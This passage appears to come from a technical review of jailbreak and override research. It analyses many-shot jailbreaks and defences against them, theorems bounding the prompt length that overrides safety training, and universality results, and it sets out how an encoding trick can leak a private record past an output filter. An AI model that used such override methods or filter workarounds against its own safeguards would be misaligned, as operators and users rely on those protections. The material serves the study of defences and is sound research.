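Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts, but their data support only the claim about task prompts. In the main test, they report that refusal examples improved role prompts by an average of 2.2 points, but this average excludes a model in reasoning mode that their task-prompt averages include. Including it turns the gain into a loss of 0.9 points. Across all four of their benchmarks, every combination of prompt and examples had a negative average effect, from −0.6 to −4.0 points, though the effects varied widely between cases.

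Their explanation also has a gap. They argue that examples draw attention away from the task prompt because attention weights must add up to one. But the role prompt is in the same position before the examples, so it should lose attention too.

The examples bear on the suspected tradeoff because they contained answers to everyday questions. Like the ordinary chat in Kariyappa and Suh's experiment, such answers should barely move the log-odds, yet they raised V.

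Reasoning mode lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of safe replies by 4.9 to 15.9 points with every combination. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, by contrast, written reasoning helped Hermes-4 70B keep to its instruction.

### Later models

More recent models resist long runs of harmful examples better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the attack's success rate still rose with the number of examples, but reached only 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 at 256 examples. Both models now have successors. A low rate on this test doesn't mean a model is hard to override in general. Against GPT-4o, 32 harmful examples succeeded about 10% of the time, but a conversation that escalated gradually succeeded on every request in one test set.

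Chen and colleagues then added a single exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's final request. With up to 256 harmful examples in the context, the added exchange kept the success rate at about 4% or less in all four models they tested. Its position made a large difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 63.5% with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end.

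A Bayesian who treated all examples alike would give the refusal the same weight wherever it appeared, and that weight would offset only a few of the harmful examples. So these models don't simply add up evidence. Anil and colleagues had found something similar in Claude 2.0, where placing twenty refusals before 205 harmful examples lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while placing warnings before and after the harmful examples lowered it to 2%.

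Chen and colleagues explain override as temporary fine-tuning, in which each harmful example acts like a training step. In two small models, they found that the internal representation of a fixed harmful request moved steadily toward those of harmless requests as they added examples. Their mathematics adds little to this observation, because they define the effect of the context as the effect of a training step and so assume the equivalence they are supposed to prove. The theory is also meant to explain why the effect grows with the number of examples, but the step uses the average of the examples' gradients, so its expected size doesn't grow with that number unless the learning rate does.

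Some of the measurements should also be read with caution. For Qwen2.5-7B without a defence, the main comparison gives a success rate of 39.5% with 32 examples, but the test that varies the number of examples gives 22.0% with 32 and 39.5% with 256.

The added refusal had little effect on standard benchmark scores. Llama's average over seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and it refused harmless requests about as often as before. But none of these benchmarks measures how well a model learns a new task from many examples. A refusal between the last question and the answer interrupts harmless patterns as well as harmful ones, so this defence could well reduce A without the published scores showing it.

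A better test would use models that differ a lot in how much they gain from examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model given extra training on tabular classification tasks to help it learn more from examples. Going from 8 to 512 examples improved its accuracy by over 15%, compared with about 4.7% for GPT-5-mini and 1.8% for o3-mini. Measuring override in that model before and after the extra training would show whether a large, deliberate increase in A also raises V.

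## How long a prompt must be to override trained behaviour

Experiments with many-example prompts have measured how much text it took to override particular models. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives a prompt length and proves that it is enough to override any model that meets the paper's assumptions. If those assumptions hold, training that makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it can't protect a model against every prompt.

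Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence on one behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's behaviour score is the average score of the next sentence it would write, so it depends on the prompt.

The framework then splits the probability that the model gives to any text into two parts:

P(text) = αP₋(text) + (1 − α)P₊(text).

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the prior probability of P₋. It is as if one of the two components had generated the whole text and a reader had to work out which.

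The main theorem needs two conditions. First, the bad component's score must stay at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Second, the two components must be distinguishable, which means that in text generated by the bad component, each new sentence provides on average more than β units of evidence for that component over the good one. Evidence is measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so an English pair that is three times as likely under the overriding concept provides log 3, or about 1.1 units.

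Theorem 1 then guarantees that some prompt of

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β

sentences brings the model's score below γ + ε.

### Why a few sentences are enough

To build the prompt, let the bad component write n sentences. Each adds more than β units on average, so the average total is more than nβ. At least one text of n sentences must reach the average, and the attacker uses that one. For this prompt,

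P₊(prompt)/P₋(prompt) < e^(−βn).

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the good component are now below e^(−βn)(1 − α)/α. The two components' scores differ by at most 2, so the model's score is within 2e^(−βn)(1 − α)/α of the bad component's score. Setting e^(−βn) to αε/4 makes this distance smaller than ε, and solving for n gives the length in the theorem. (The argument would also work with log 2 in place of log 4.)

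For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. This puts α between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. With ε = 0.1, the values most favourable to the attacker give a prompt length of (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/20, or about 1.1 sentences, and the least favourable give (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 6.7. Reducing α from the largest estimate to the smallest makes the bad component 160,000 times rarer but adds only 2.4 sentences, even with β = 5.

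The attacker can even use a random text from the bad component. If the evidence also has a variance of at most σ² per sentence, such a text works with probability 1 − δ once its length exceeds both twice the length in Theorem 1 and 4σ²/(β²δ). With β = 20, σ² = 50, δ = 0.1 and log 1/α = 18, five sentences are enough with probability 0.9.

### System prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

An operator's safety instructions come before the attacker's text, so the attacker has to outweigh them. Theorem 2 covers a preset prompt of m sentences that the good component wrote, where each sentence provides on average at most β' units of evidence for the good component. With probability 1 − δ, an overriding prompt exists of length

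(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β + (β'/β)m + (σ/β)√(m/δ) + 1.

(The published statement has log 1/δ where the proof gives log 1/ε.) The second term cancels the average evidence in the preset prompt, and the third allows for a preset prompt with more evidence than average. The extra sentence at the end is a bad one, which helps distinguish components that may look alike on neutral text.

For a ten-sentence preset prompt with β = 20, β' = 30, σ² = 50, δ = ε = 0.1 and log 1/α = 18, the four terms are about 1.1, 15, 3.5 and 1, so the bound is about 21 sentences. But when Wolf and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 2 13B a default safety prompt, the prompt delayed the override by only about one sentence. The preset prompt's length doesn't explain the difference, because even a single preset sentence would raise the bound by 3.6 sentences.

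One reason for the gap is that the theorem gives a sufficient length, and a much shorter prompt may also work. The value of β' is also doubtful, because it should describe text from the good component, but Wolf and colleagues estimated it from a badly behaved model's text, and the two can differ a lot.

Treating a system prompt as a sample from the good component is also odd, because the prompt consists mostly of instructions that a bad assistant can receive too. "Answer only in French" is evidence for French replies only to the extent that it appears more often before French replies than before English ones. Ten such sentences could easily provide less evidence than one sentence of open misbehaviour.

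In a conversation, the model's own replies counteract the user's prompt in the same way. Theorem 3 assumes that these replies come from the good component, so the user's text has to outweigh each of them. With the numbers above and five replies of two sentences each, the user needs about 39 sentences in total, compared with two in a single message.

Real conversations can instead favour the attacker. For example, gradual escalation overrode GPT-4o's trained behaviour far more often than a single prompt of harmful examples did, probably because each reply is slightly more harmful than the last, so the replies become evidence for the bad component.

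*RAPO* (2026) has a similar result for models that reason in writing before they reply. It represents a prompt as an equal mixture of one harmful goal and k harmless concepts wrapped around it. The number of safe reasoning steps the model needs to refuse such a prompt grows at least in proportion to k. Theorem 3 gives the reverse requirement, that the attacker's text must grow with the model's. Both relationships are linear, so the outcome depends on the constants of proportionality and on which side can produce more text.

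Theorem 4 covers best-of-n sampling, in which the operator generates n replies and a scoring program picks the best. The chosen reply is bad only if all n replies come from the bad component. To make that likely, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, which is 1.4 for a thousand replies and β = 5. The proof assumes that the scoring program always recognises a good reply, so against a real one the attacker would probably need even fewer extra sentences.

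### Stand-ins for the two components

Nobody knows how to split a real model into P₋ and P₊, so Wolf and colleagues used two models as stand-ins. The bad component was a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they fine-tuned on several hundred statements showing one bad behaviour, such as disagreeableness. The good component was the unmodified chat model.

To estimate β, they had the bad stand-in write texts of increasing length and then sampled 64 continuations of each. For the behaviour they call agreeableness, a continuation provided about 20 to 30 units of evidence on average, whatever the length of the text before it. For hostility to immigration, the average was roughly half that. These values are for continuations of eight tokens, not whole sentences.

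A second experiment tested the override itself by giving the chat model longer and longer texts from a bad stand-in and measuring how far its predictions were from the stand-in's. The predictions converged, and a straight line fitted to the measurements for the first three sentences gave a ratio log(1/α)/β of about 3. The researchers also sampled 32 replies after each sentence of ten such texts and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each reply was good or bad. Every reply was still good after one sentence, and the replies turned bad at around the predicted length.

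The agreement is encouraging, but the two measurements are not independent, because once the chat model predicts nearly the same text as the bad stand-in, its replies have to be bad too. The experiment supports the idea that a few sentences can move a model from one pattern of behaviour to another, but it can't show that the model began as a mixture of two components.

The two experiments also used different stand-ins for the bad component. The first was trained on statements separated by line breaks, and its text did not override the chat model's good behaviour. Wolf and colleagues chose this format because the chat model had to keep behaving well to serve as the good component. The second was trained on statements separated by the markers that divide a user's turn from the assistant's, and its text did override the chat model's behaviour.

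With β = 20 and log 1/α between 18 and 30, the first stand-in's text should have overridden the chat model within two sentences. It didn't, so probably either that stand-in is not a component of the chat model or its α is far below the estimates. The figure of 1.1 sentences therefore combines a β from text that failed to override the model with an α from text that succeeded.

The turn markers may explain the difference. They probably made some of the bad statements look like the model's own earlier replies. Without the markers, such statements looked like text a user had pasted in, which is weaker evidence about how the assistant behaves.

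Wolf and colleagues repeated the test on the base version of Llama 2 13B, which has had no safety training. Bad replies appeared after a single sentence, and β was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of its value for the chat model. They suggest that safety training may lower α but raise β, in which case the two effects could cancel out. For instance, if training raised log(1/α) from 6 to 30 and β from 1 to 5, the ratio log(1/α)/β would stay at 6. However, the base model's text used line breaks and the chat model's used turn markers, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of format.

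### The shortest prompt that could work

Theorem 1 gives a sufficient prompt length. To know that a model is safe from short prompts, a developer needs a necessary length, below which no prompt works. Wolf and colleagues don't give one, but it follows from their mixture if the amount of evidence a sentence can provide is limited.

Suppose that no sentence provides more than b units of evidence for the bad component, whatever comes before it. After n sentences, the log-odds of the bad component are at most

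log[α/(1 − α)] + nb.

The bad component can't become the more likely one until this reaches zero, so the attacker needs at least

log[(1 − α)/α]/b ≈ log(1/α)/b

sentences. If the prompt is k sentences shorter than that, the odds on the bad component are at most e^(−kb).

This lower bound resembles the main term of Theorem 1, with b in place of β. But β is the average evidence in text that the bad component generates, while b is the most evidence any sentence can carry. In the French example, every pair carries log 3 units, so b and β are equal. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, the lower bound is 6.3 pairs, and the odds first exceed 1 to 1 at the seventh pair.

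For real text, b could be large. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assume in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that every token has a probability of at least c₂ in every context. A text of T tokens can then provide at most T log(1/c₂) units. If c₂ is one in ten million, a single token can provide up to 16 units and a 20-token sentence up to 322. With log 1/α = 30, the lower bound rules out only single-token prompts.

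A useful lower bound therefore needs a much smaller b, and nobody has measured b for a deployed model. It also needs the good component to stay good after every prompt, which Theorem 1 doesn't assume. Otherwise a strange prompt could make the good component behave badly without changing the odds.

Researchers have proved minimum lengths for a simpler target, a program that labels requests as harmful or safe. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) run such a detector on many copies of a request, with random tokens replaced in each, and average its outputs. An attacker who changes only a few tokens can't move the average far. On a standard set of harmful requests, they prove that a detector built on GPT-4o withstands any change of up to 2.02 tokens on average. When the attacker can alter only a region at the end of the request, a detector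 built on Llama-3-8B withstands changes of up to 6.41 tokens on average.

These guarantees need no assumptions about α or β, but they cover only a few words. The method would also be hard to apply to a model that has to learn from its context, because random replacements would corrupt the examples.

### What a cap on untrusted text would cost

If short prompts can't override a model, an operator could limit how much text an untrusted user may supply. With log 1/α = 18 and English pairs that carry 1.1 units each, the operator could allow up to 16 pairs, because the bad component would become more likely than the good one at 17.

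The same cap limits harmless learning. If harmless examples also carry 1.1 units each, a task that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 takes seven examples to learn, and one that starts at 1 to a billion takes 19. The model can learn only the first task under the cap. In general, a cap short enough to prevent an override also prevents the model from learning any task that starts out less likely than the forbidden behaviour.

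So the tradeoff is provable for copies of one model that differ only in their caps. A longer cap lets the model learn more tasks but, beyond a certain length, also lets users override it. As with learning efficiency in the Bayesian account, the tradeoff disappears if the developer can lower α without changing anything else, because a smaller α makes a longer cap safe.

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) uses a bound on learning that doesn't require the model to be Bayesian. Suppose the user wants one of K equally likely tasks, and the context carries at most B units of information about which one. Any method of choosing then picks the wrong task with probability at least

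1 − (B + log 2)/log K.

This bound can be combined with the cap. If no sentence carries more than b units of evidence between any two tasks, then n sentences carry at most nb units of information. A cap that rules out an override keeps nb below log 1/α, so the model can identify the right task at most

(log 1/α + log 2)/log K

of the time. With log 1/α = 18, this is 68% for a trillion tasks. For fewer than about 130 million tasks it is above 100%, so the bound doesn't show that the cap costs anything.

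That tradeoff is very mild, but only if harmless examples are as informative as the attacker's best sentences. In practice they may be much less informative, and the operator has to set the cap on prompt length low enough to stop the attacker. For example, if log 1/α = 30 and each of the attacker's sentences carries 5 units, the cap is five sentences. Five harmless examples at 1.1 units each multiply a task's odds by only 243, so the model can't learn any task whose initial odds are below about 1 in 240. If each of the attacker's sentences carries 20 units, the cap is one sentence.

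Such caps would rule out most uses of long prompts, including summarising a report or learning a classification scheme from hundreds of examples. How much a cap restricts useful work therefore depends mainly on how much more persuasive the attacker's text is than ordinary examples, and the theorems do not establish the size of that difference.

### What the theorems assume

All four theorems require α to be above zero, so neither they nor the general Bayesian argument apply to a bad component with a prior of exactly zero. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) make a similar assumption in *Mission Impossible*, but use a different framework. They divide a prompt into a concept (the subject of the request) and a query (how the request is presented), and the attacker may change only the query. They also consider whole answers, whereas Wolf and colleagues score only the next sentence and therefore count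 a reply as bad if it starts badly, even if it is later corrected.

Su and colleagues prove that an attacker can still find a successful query after safety training if harmful answers remain among the model's possible outputs. They support this assumption with experiments in which researchers extracted harmful answers from trained models just by changing how the program samples words. They also propose a change to the training objective that made models more resistant to two sets of attacks without lowering a chat-quality score. Although they argue that jailbreaks can't be prevented, they find that better training lowers the average V.

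Theorem 1 requires a bad component that stays bad after every prompt, including one that asks it to stop. Otherwise, a prompt might select that component and still get a good reply. This condition is strong. Any distribution over text can be split in two, as Wolf and colleagues point out, for example by the sources of the training data, but few of the people whose writing is in that data behave badly no matter what they are told.

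Distinguishability must also last through the prompt, though Wolf and colleagues show that it can fade slowly. If the evidence from the nth sentence shrinks like 1/n^η, with η between 0 and 1, the total evidence still grows without limit. For example, if the nth sentence provides 5/√n units, the longest estimate rises from 6.7 sentences to 17. The curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to their persona experiments has this form.

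If η is above 1, the total is finite. For example, if the nth sentence provides 5/n² units, even an infinitely long prompt provides only about 8.2, too little to overcome a log 1/α of 18. The theorem would therefore not cover a model that discounts long runs of suspicious text steeply enough, even though its α is above zero.

The condition could also fail because the user writes the prompt in a real conversation. The theorem uses the probability that each component would have written it, but an insult in a novel that a user wants summarised is hardly evidence that the assistant is rude. If the input reliably marks who wrote what, and the model uses those marks, each sentence of user text could provide almost no evidence, and no prompt length would be guaranteed to override the trained behaviour. The chat model's different reactions to line breaks and turn markers fit this explanation, though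 Wolf and colleagues didn't set out to test it.

### A learning theorem applied to bad behaviour

None of the four theorems has a term for general in-context learning, even though their proof comes from a theory of learning. Wies and colleagues prove that a model trained on a mixture of tasks can learn each task from examples in its context. The number of examples it needs grows roughly like log(1/prior) divided by the evidence that distinguishes the task from the others. If the task is a bad behaviour, this expression becomes log(1/α)/β.

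The learning theorem holds even when the labels in the examples are random, because the inputs alone can identify the task. An attacker's examples might therefore work even if their answers were wrong.

The shared proof shows that one mechanism can produce both in-context learning and override. But it doesn't imply that a model that learns quickly in context is also quickly overridden, because the prior and the amount of evidence per example can differ between tasks.

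The guarantees also cover different ranges. The learning theorem requires each example to provide more than 8 log(1/c₁c₂) units of evidence, where c₁ is at most 1 and measures how independent consecutive examples are. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, c₂ is at most 1/32,000, so the threshold is at least 83 units, about four times the largest estimate of β. Theorem 1 only requires β to be positive, because the attacker chooses the prompt, while the examples in the learning theorem are random.

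Wies and colleagues define learnability for a whole class of tasks, each with a prior of at least c₃ > 0. If the class includes the forbidden behaviour, a model that learns the whole class is overridable by definition, which is the circular version of the tradeoff. If the class contains only permitted tasks, the model can learn all of them however small α is.

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the worst-case V in the tradeoff inequality that is the same for good and bad learners. If a model's bad component meets the theorem's conditions, an overriding prompt exists whether the model needs three examples or a thousand to learn a harmless task. The function g is therefore constant, so the theorem is an impossibility result for this kind of model and doesn't show a tradeoff.

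## Whether a model that can compute anything from a prompt can be made to do anything

Unlike the prompt-length theorems, universality theorems do not assume that the model already contains a bad component. They show that one model with fixed weights can carry out any task in a very large class if it receives the right prompt, even if nothing like that task appeared in its training. Since breaking a rule is also a task, these theorems may seem to imply that no sufficiently general model can be protected from override.

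### A transformer that runs programs

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, construct a single finite transformer that can compute every computable function, meaning any function a program can compute with enough time and memory. Each function has its own prompt. Given that prompt followed by an input of any length, the transformer generates a finite series of intermediate steps and then the correct answer.

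The prompt is a program for a very simple machine, which has two tapes of zeros and ones and a head pointing to one cell on each. An instruction can move a head by one cell, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what the cell holds, or halt. Five instructions are enough to flip a bit:

- 0: if the cell on tape A holds 0, go to instruction 3
- 1: write 0 on tape A
- 2: halt
- 3: write 1 on tape A
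- 4: halt

(The real construction encodes each input bit in two cells, which this example ignores.)

The transformer's weights hold a general procedure for following such instructions. After each step the transformer writes down what it did, and it uses this record to reconstruct what the tapes hold. It needs the record because a transformer that has to answer immediately can't even determine whether the number of ones in a string is odd for strings of every length. The method is also fairly efficient, taking at most on the order of t log t steps for a computation that takes a standard Turing machine t steps.

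Qiu and colleagues chose these weights by hand. They also assume exact arithmetic and "hardmax" attention, which puts all of its weight on the best-matching positions, whereas the softmax in real models gives every position at least a little weight. The theorem shows that one such transformer exists, but not that training on ordinary text would produce anything similar. It therefore doesn't establish a result about a whole class of models, which a tradeoff theorem must do.

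### Prefixes that store a function

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for prefixes, which are lists of vectors that a developer inserts before the input at every layer. Unlike a text prompt, a prefix can contain any vectors, including ones that don't correspond to words.

Their construction uses one attention head to look up values in a table. The prefix stores a set of control points p₁, p₂ and so on, along with the value of the target function f at each. For an input x, the head outputs approximately

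Σ f(pₖ)e^(λpₖ·x) / Σ e^(λpₖ·x),

which is an average of the stored values that gives nearby points more weight. All the points lie on a sphere, where a larger dot product always means a shorter distance. With λ = 10, a control point 10° from the input gets nearly 130 times the weight of one 60° away. With enough control points and a large enough λ, the average comes as close as desired to any continuous function on the sphere. The weights stay the same throughout, so whoever writes the prefix chooses the function.

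The prefix may have to be extremely long. *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov's (2025) thesis, explains that the length proven sufficient grows like ε^−(10+14m+4m²), where ε is the permitted error and m is the dimension of the sphere. In the smallest case the theorem covers, m = 8, halving the error multiplies this length by about 10^114. Petrov notes that the bound may be far from tight.

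Petrov, Torr and Bibi ask whether it is possible at all to prevent undesirable behaviour in a transformer, but add that their construction needs very specific weights, so the risk may not apply to real models. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, also note that the proof comes with no experiments and doesn't imply that anyone could find such prefixes in practice.

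Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that almost every one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class if given a suitable soft prompt. The soft prompt is a list of vectors inserted only before the first layer. They find these vectors by solving linear equations that involve the random weights and samples of the target function.

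This result shows that more networks are universal, but it also weakens the link between universality and in-context learning. There is no reason to expect an untrained network to infer a task from three plain examples, so its A is presumably close to zero. Whoever solves the equations does the learning and gives the network the solution. If even an untrained network can be universal in this sense, universality is a poor measure of A, and a proof that starts from universality can't show that V rises with A. The result also requires that the user can supply arbitrary vectors, which an operator can prevent by accepting only text.

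### What prefixes do to small trained models

Petrov's experiments on small trained transformers gave much more modest results. One model, trained to sort digits in ascending order, had 0% accuracy at sorting them in descending order with any prefix that training found. Retraining all of its weights raised the accuracy to 85%.

Within a single layer, a prefix can't change how attention divides among the other parts of the input. If two words receive 75% and 25% of the attention and a prefix takes 20% of the total, they are left with 60% and 20%, still three to one. The prefix can only add a bias to the layer's output. (The universal construction avoids this limit because its inputs attend to the table in the prefix and have no need to attend to one another.)

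That bias is enough to select a skill the model already has. When Petrov trained a model on four tasks, a prefix of a single vector could select any of them with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two of the tasks, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But accuracy was only 1% on a counting task the model hadn't been trained on. In a related test, changing the model's weights using as many adjustable values as a prefix has gave 92% accuracy on the counting task, compared with 0% for the prefix.

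If large models behave the same way, a prompt can't elicit a forbidden behaviour that needs a skill the model lacks. This would protect against some dangerous abilities but not against most instruction overrides, because overrides such as answering in English or printing a customer's record need only skills the model already uses legitimately.

### Counting text prompts

A text prompt can select only from a finite menu. If the vocabulary has W tokens (V already stands for the override rate), there are W^k prompts of k tokens, so a model without randomness can show at most W^k behaviours in response to them. Selecting any one of M behaviours therefore takes at least

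log M / log W

tokens. For example, there are 2^1,000 ways to sort 1,000 products into two categories. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model needs a prompt of at least 67 tokens before every one of these schemes can be available. Wider learning needs longer prompts, whatever the model.

Random sampling hardly changes this. A prompt can give at most two replies a probability of one half or more, so all the nine-token prompts together can make at most one in 16,000 of the possible ten-token replies that likely. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. But most ten-token strings are gibberish, so an operator can't use the limit to determine whether a prompt can elicit a particular harmful reply.

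The counting bound also doesn't imply a tradeoff, because it limits only the number of behaviours a model can show, and the rules could permit all W^k of them. If prompts can select more behaviours than the rules permit, some of those behaviours must be forbidden, but this only restates the circular version of the tradeoff.

The bound doesn't apply to vectors, because there are infinitely many of them. Llama 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a one-token prompt can produce at most 32,000 different completions. Petrov replaced that token with a vector and, by varying the vector, found 46,812 different ten-token completions in a search that was not exhaustive.

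### Tasks that no text prompt can solve

Yu and colleagues also prove that text prompts of polynomial length cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task. A task is a set of queries with a required answer to each, and a prompt has polynomial length if it is at most a constant times a fixed power of the longest answer's length. For some sets of queries, every transformer in their framework has some choice of required answers that no prompt of polynomial length can make it give.

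The proof uses two queries that need different answers. As the prompt gets longer, softmax attention spreads over more text and each query has less influence, until the model responds to both in almost the same way. A short prompt would avoid this, but by the counting bound it can't specify every possible long answer. If the answers have a maximum length, this obstacle disappears, and Yu and colleagues show that a transformer designed for a typical set of queries can be prompted to give any answers to them.

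Yu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' result, because Qiu and colleagues use a specially constructed transformer. That can't be the full explanation, because the theorem covers constructed transformers too. The more important difference is probably that Qiu and colleagues use hardmax attention, which can keep all its weight on one relevant position however long the prompt becomes. They also let the transformer write intermediate steps before its answer, whereas Yu and colleagues score only the answer.

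The theorem offers operators little reassurance, because an attacker doesn't need to make the model solve every task. One bad reply may be enough, and an attacker who wants the same reply to every query isn't hindered if a long prompt leaves the query with little influence on the reply.

The same mathematics can also work against the operator. Yu and colleagues prove that a short prompt has almost no effect on the average token of a sufficiently long answer. A one-line system instruction is a short prompt, so its influence should eventually fade too. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this would happen in a deployed model. Gemma-4-31B-IT stopped following its English-only rule after eight ordinary exchanges, which looks similar, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

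### Prompting as a control problem

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) studies prompting with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs. Part of the model's input is fixed, and a controller may add up to k tokens. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of those tokens can produce. If the fixed part is the system instructions, a worst-case override is possible exactly when the reachable set contains a forbidden output.

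They prove a limit on the reachable set of a single attention layer. The layer's output is the sum of a contribution from the fixed text and one from the added tokens. To reach a target, the added tokens must cancel whatever part of the fixed text's contribution points away from it. The target is out of reach if

size of the part to be cancelled > kγ,

where γ limits how much each added token can cancel. If that size is 6 and γ is 0.5, for example, no prompt of 11 tokens or fewer can reach the target.

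A longer fixed text can lower γ, because its tokens take attention away from the added ones. But γ also grows exponentially with the size of the layer's weights and token vectors, so it can easily be too large for the bound to rule out anything. The theorem also doesn't apply to real models, because they have many layers.

Bhargava and colleagues also measured reachability in Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short passages from Wikipedia, chose a target next token, and searched for up to ten added tokens that would make the target the model's top choice.

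| Target token | Share reached with at most ten added tokens |
|---|---|
| The true next token | at least 97% in all three models |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | at least 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking (Falcon-7b) | 46% |

The share of outputs still out of reach was roughly log-linear in prompt length. Adding four or fewer tokens made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

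These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work. The counting bound can't explain the failures, because Falcon has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are 65,536 times as many prompts as possible targets even with only two tokens per prompt.

For the evenly drawn target tokens that the search reached, the number of added tokens hardly depended on the target's initial probability. In the Bayesian theorems, by contrast, a smaller prior means a longer prompt. Strings found by a search may carry so much evidence per token that the prior matters little. However, the search missed 54% of the targets, and the relation might look different if it had reached them too.

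The experiment shows that a few well-chosen tokens can greatly affect the next one, but not that they can make a model break a rule throughout a reply. The models also had no system instructions to follow. Bhargava and colleagues didn't measure how well the models learn from examples, so the results can't show whether better learners are easier to steer.

### An interpreter that checks its output

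The claim that a model able to compute every function can be made to break a rule is circular in the same way. A small change to the interpreter disproves the more interesting claim that any model able to compute every permitted function can also be made to compute a forbidden one.

Let C be a program that reads a finished reply and always returns either "pass" or "fail". The checked interpreter runs whatever program the prompt contains, then tests the reply with C before outputting anything. It outputs the reply if it passes, and otherwise outputs a fixed sentence that does pass, such as "Je ne peux pas répondre."

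Every reply now passes C, whatever the prompt, so V = 0 for that rule. But the interpreter can still compute every permitted function. If all of a function's values pass C, the check never changes them, so the function's usual program still works. For the French rule, C could test whether every word is in a French dictionary. The interpreter would then block a program that gives short English answers and allow one that gives short French answers.

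The theorem of Qiu and colleagues guarantees that a transformer can do this. The checked interpreter is itself a computable function, whose input is the user's program and its data, so some prompt makes their transformer compute it for every such input. If the operator uses that prompt as the system instructions, no user input can override the rule, so universality does not make override inevitable.

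This guarantee requires a step limit on the interpreter, because the user's program might run forever. The user can supply the limit along with the program. The user's text must also reach the transformer only through the theorem's encoding for inputs, so that nobody can pass it off as part of the system instructions or the transformer's own record. The operator must hide that record, because it contains the reply before C has tested it.

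### Why Rice's theorem is not an obstacle

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no general method can decide from a program's text whether the program will ever produce a forbidden output, so it may seem to rule out such a check. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then prints a forbidden sentence. The second program produces a forbidden output exactly when P finishes. A method that could always predict forbidden outputs could therefore be used to decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

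The checked interpreter runs the second program, so it doesn't have to predict anything. If P finishes, the forbidden sentence appears and C blocks it; otherwise there is no reply to block. Rice's theorem concerns everything a program might do on any input, while C examines one finished string.

A deployed model has a limited context, so in principle a developer could test every prompt, and Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to test. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt of polynomial length makes a given transformer solve a given task is NP-complete, even when the task has only one query. The question is therefore at least as hard as any whose solutions are quick to verify. It's easy to test whether a particular prompt works, but there is no known efficient way to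 rule out all of them. The result concerns the hardest cases, however, and Bhargava and colleagues found prompts for most of their targets.

### Rules about meaning

The construction works only if C can recognise a violation from the reply itself. A dictionary test can recognise violations of "use only French words". The rule "keep customer records private" is much harder to check, because whether a reply reveals a record depends on what the reader can work out from it.

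Suppose the interpreter has access to a record, and the user's program replaces each of the record's letters with a French word from a table the user keeps. Every reply passes the dictionary test, and the user can recover the whole record. Even a check that allowed only "oui" and "non" would fail, because the program could reveal the record one bit at a time, using 800 replies for a record of 100 eight-bit characters. More generally, if C accepts at least two different replies, the user can obtain a coded version of any function the interpreter could otherwise compute, including the forbidden ones.

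The danger comes from what the model adds to the user's program, such as private records, knowledge stored in its weights or permission to act. Universality alone doesn't create this danger, because a laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and a user who supplies both the program and the data learns nothing from the model that a laptop couldn't have computed. An operator could keep the records away from the user's program entirely, without having to judge what the program means, but then the assistant couldn't tell customers when their own orders will arrive.

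## Impossibility proofs for filters placed around a model

The checked interpreter tests each reply before releasing it. Operators of real models often do something similar with separate programs. A rewriter changes the prompt before the model reads it, a prompt filter blocks some prompts, and an output filter blocks some replies. If such programs could stop every override, the model could learn freely from context and the whole system would face no tradeoff. Several recent papers prove that filters must fail in some cases, but they prove very different kinds of failure.

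### The defense trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no rewriter can have three particular properties at once. They give each prompt x a danger score f(x), which measures how far the model's behaviour on x departs from what its developer wants. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ and unsafe if its score is above τ. The rewriter D turns each prompt into another prompt, and the three properties are:

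- continuity: a small change to the prompt makes only a small change to its rewrite
- utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt
- completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt

The theorem also assumes that f is continuous, that safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't split into separate pieces.

The properties conflict because if a sequence of safe prompts converges to a prompt z, the rewriter D leaves each of them unchanged, so by continuity it must leave z unchanged too. In mathematical terms, the fixed points of D form a closed set, meaning one that contains all its limits.

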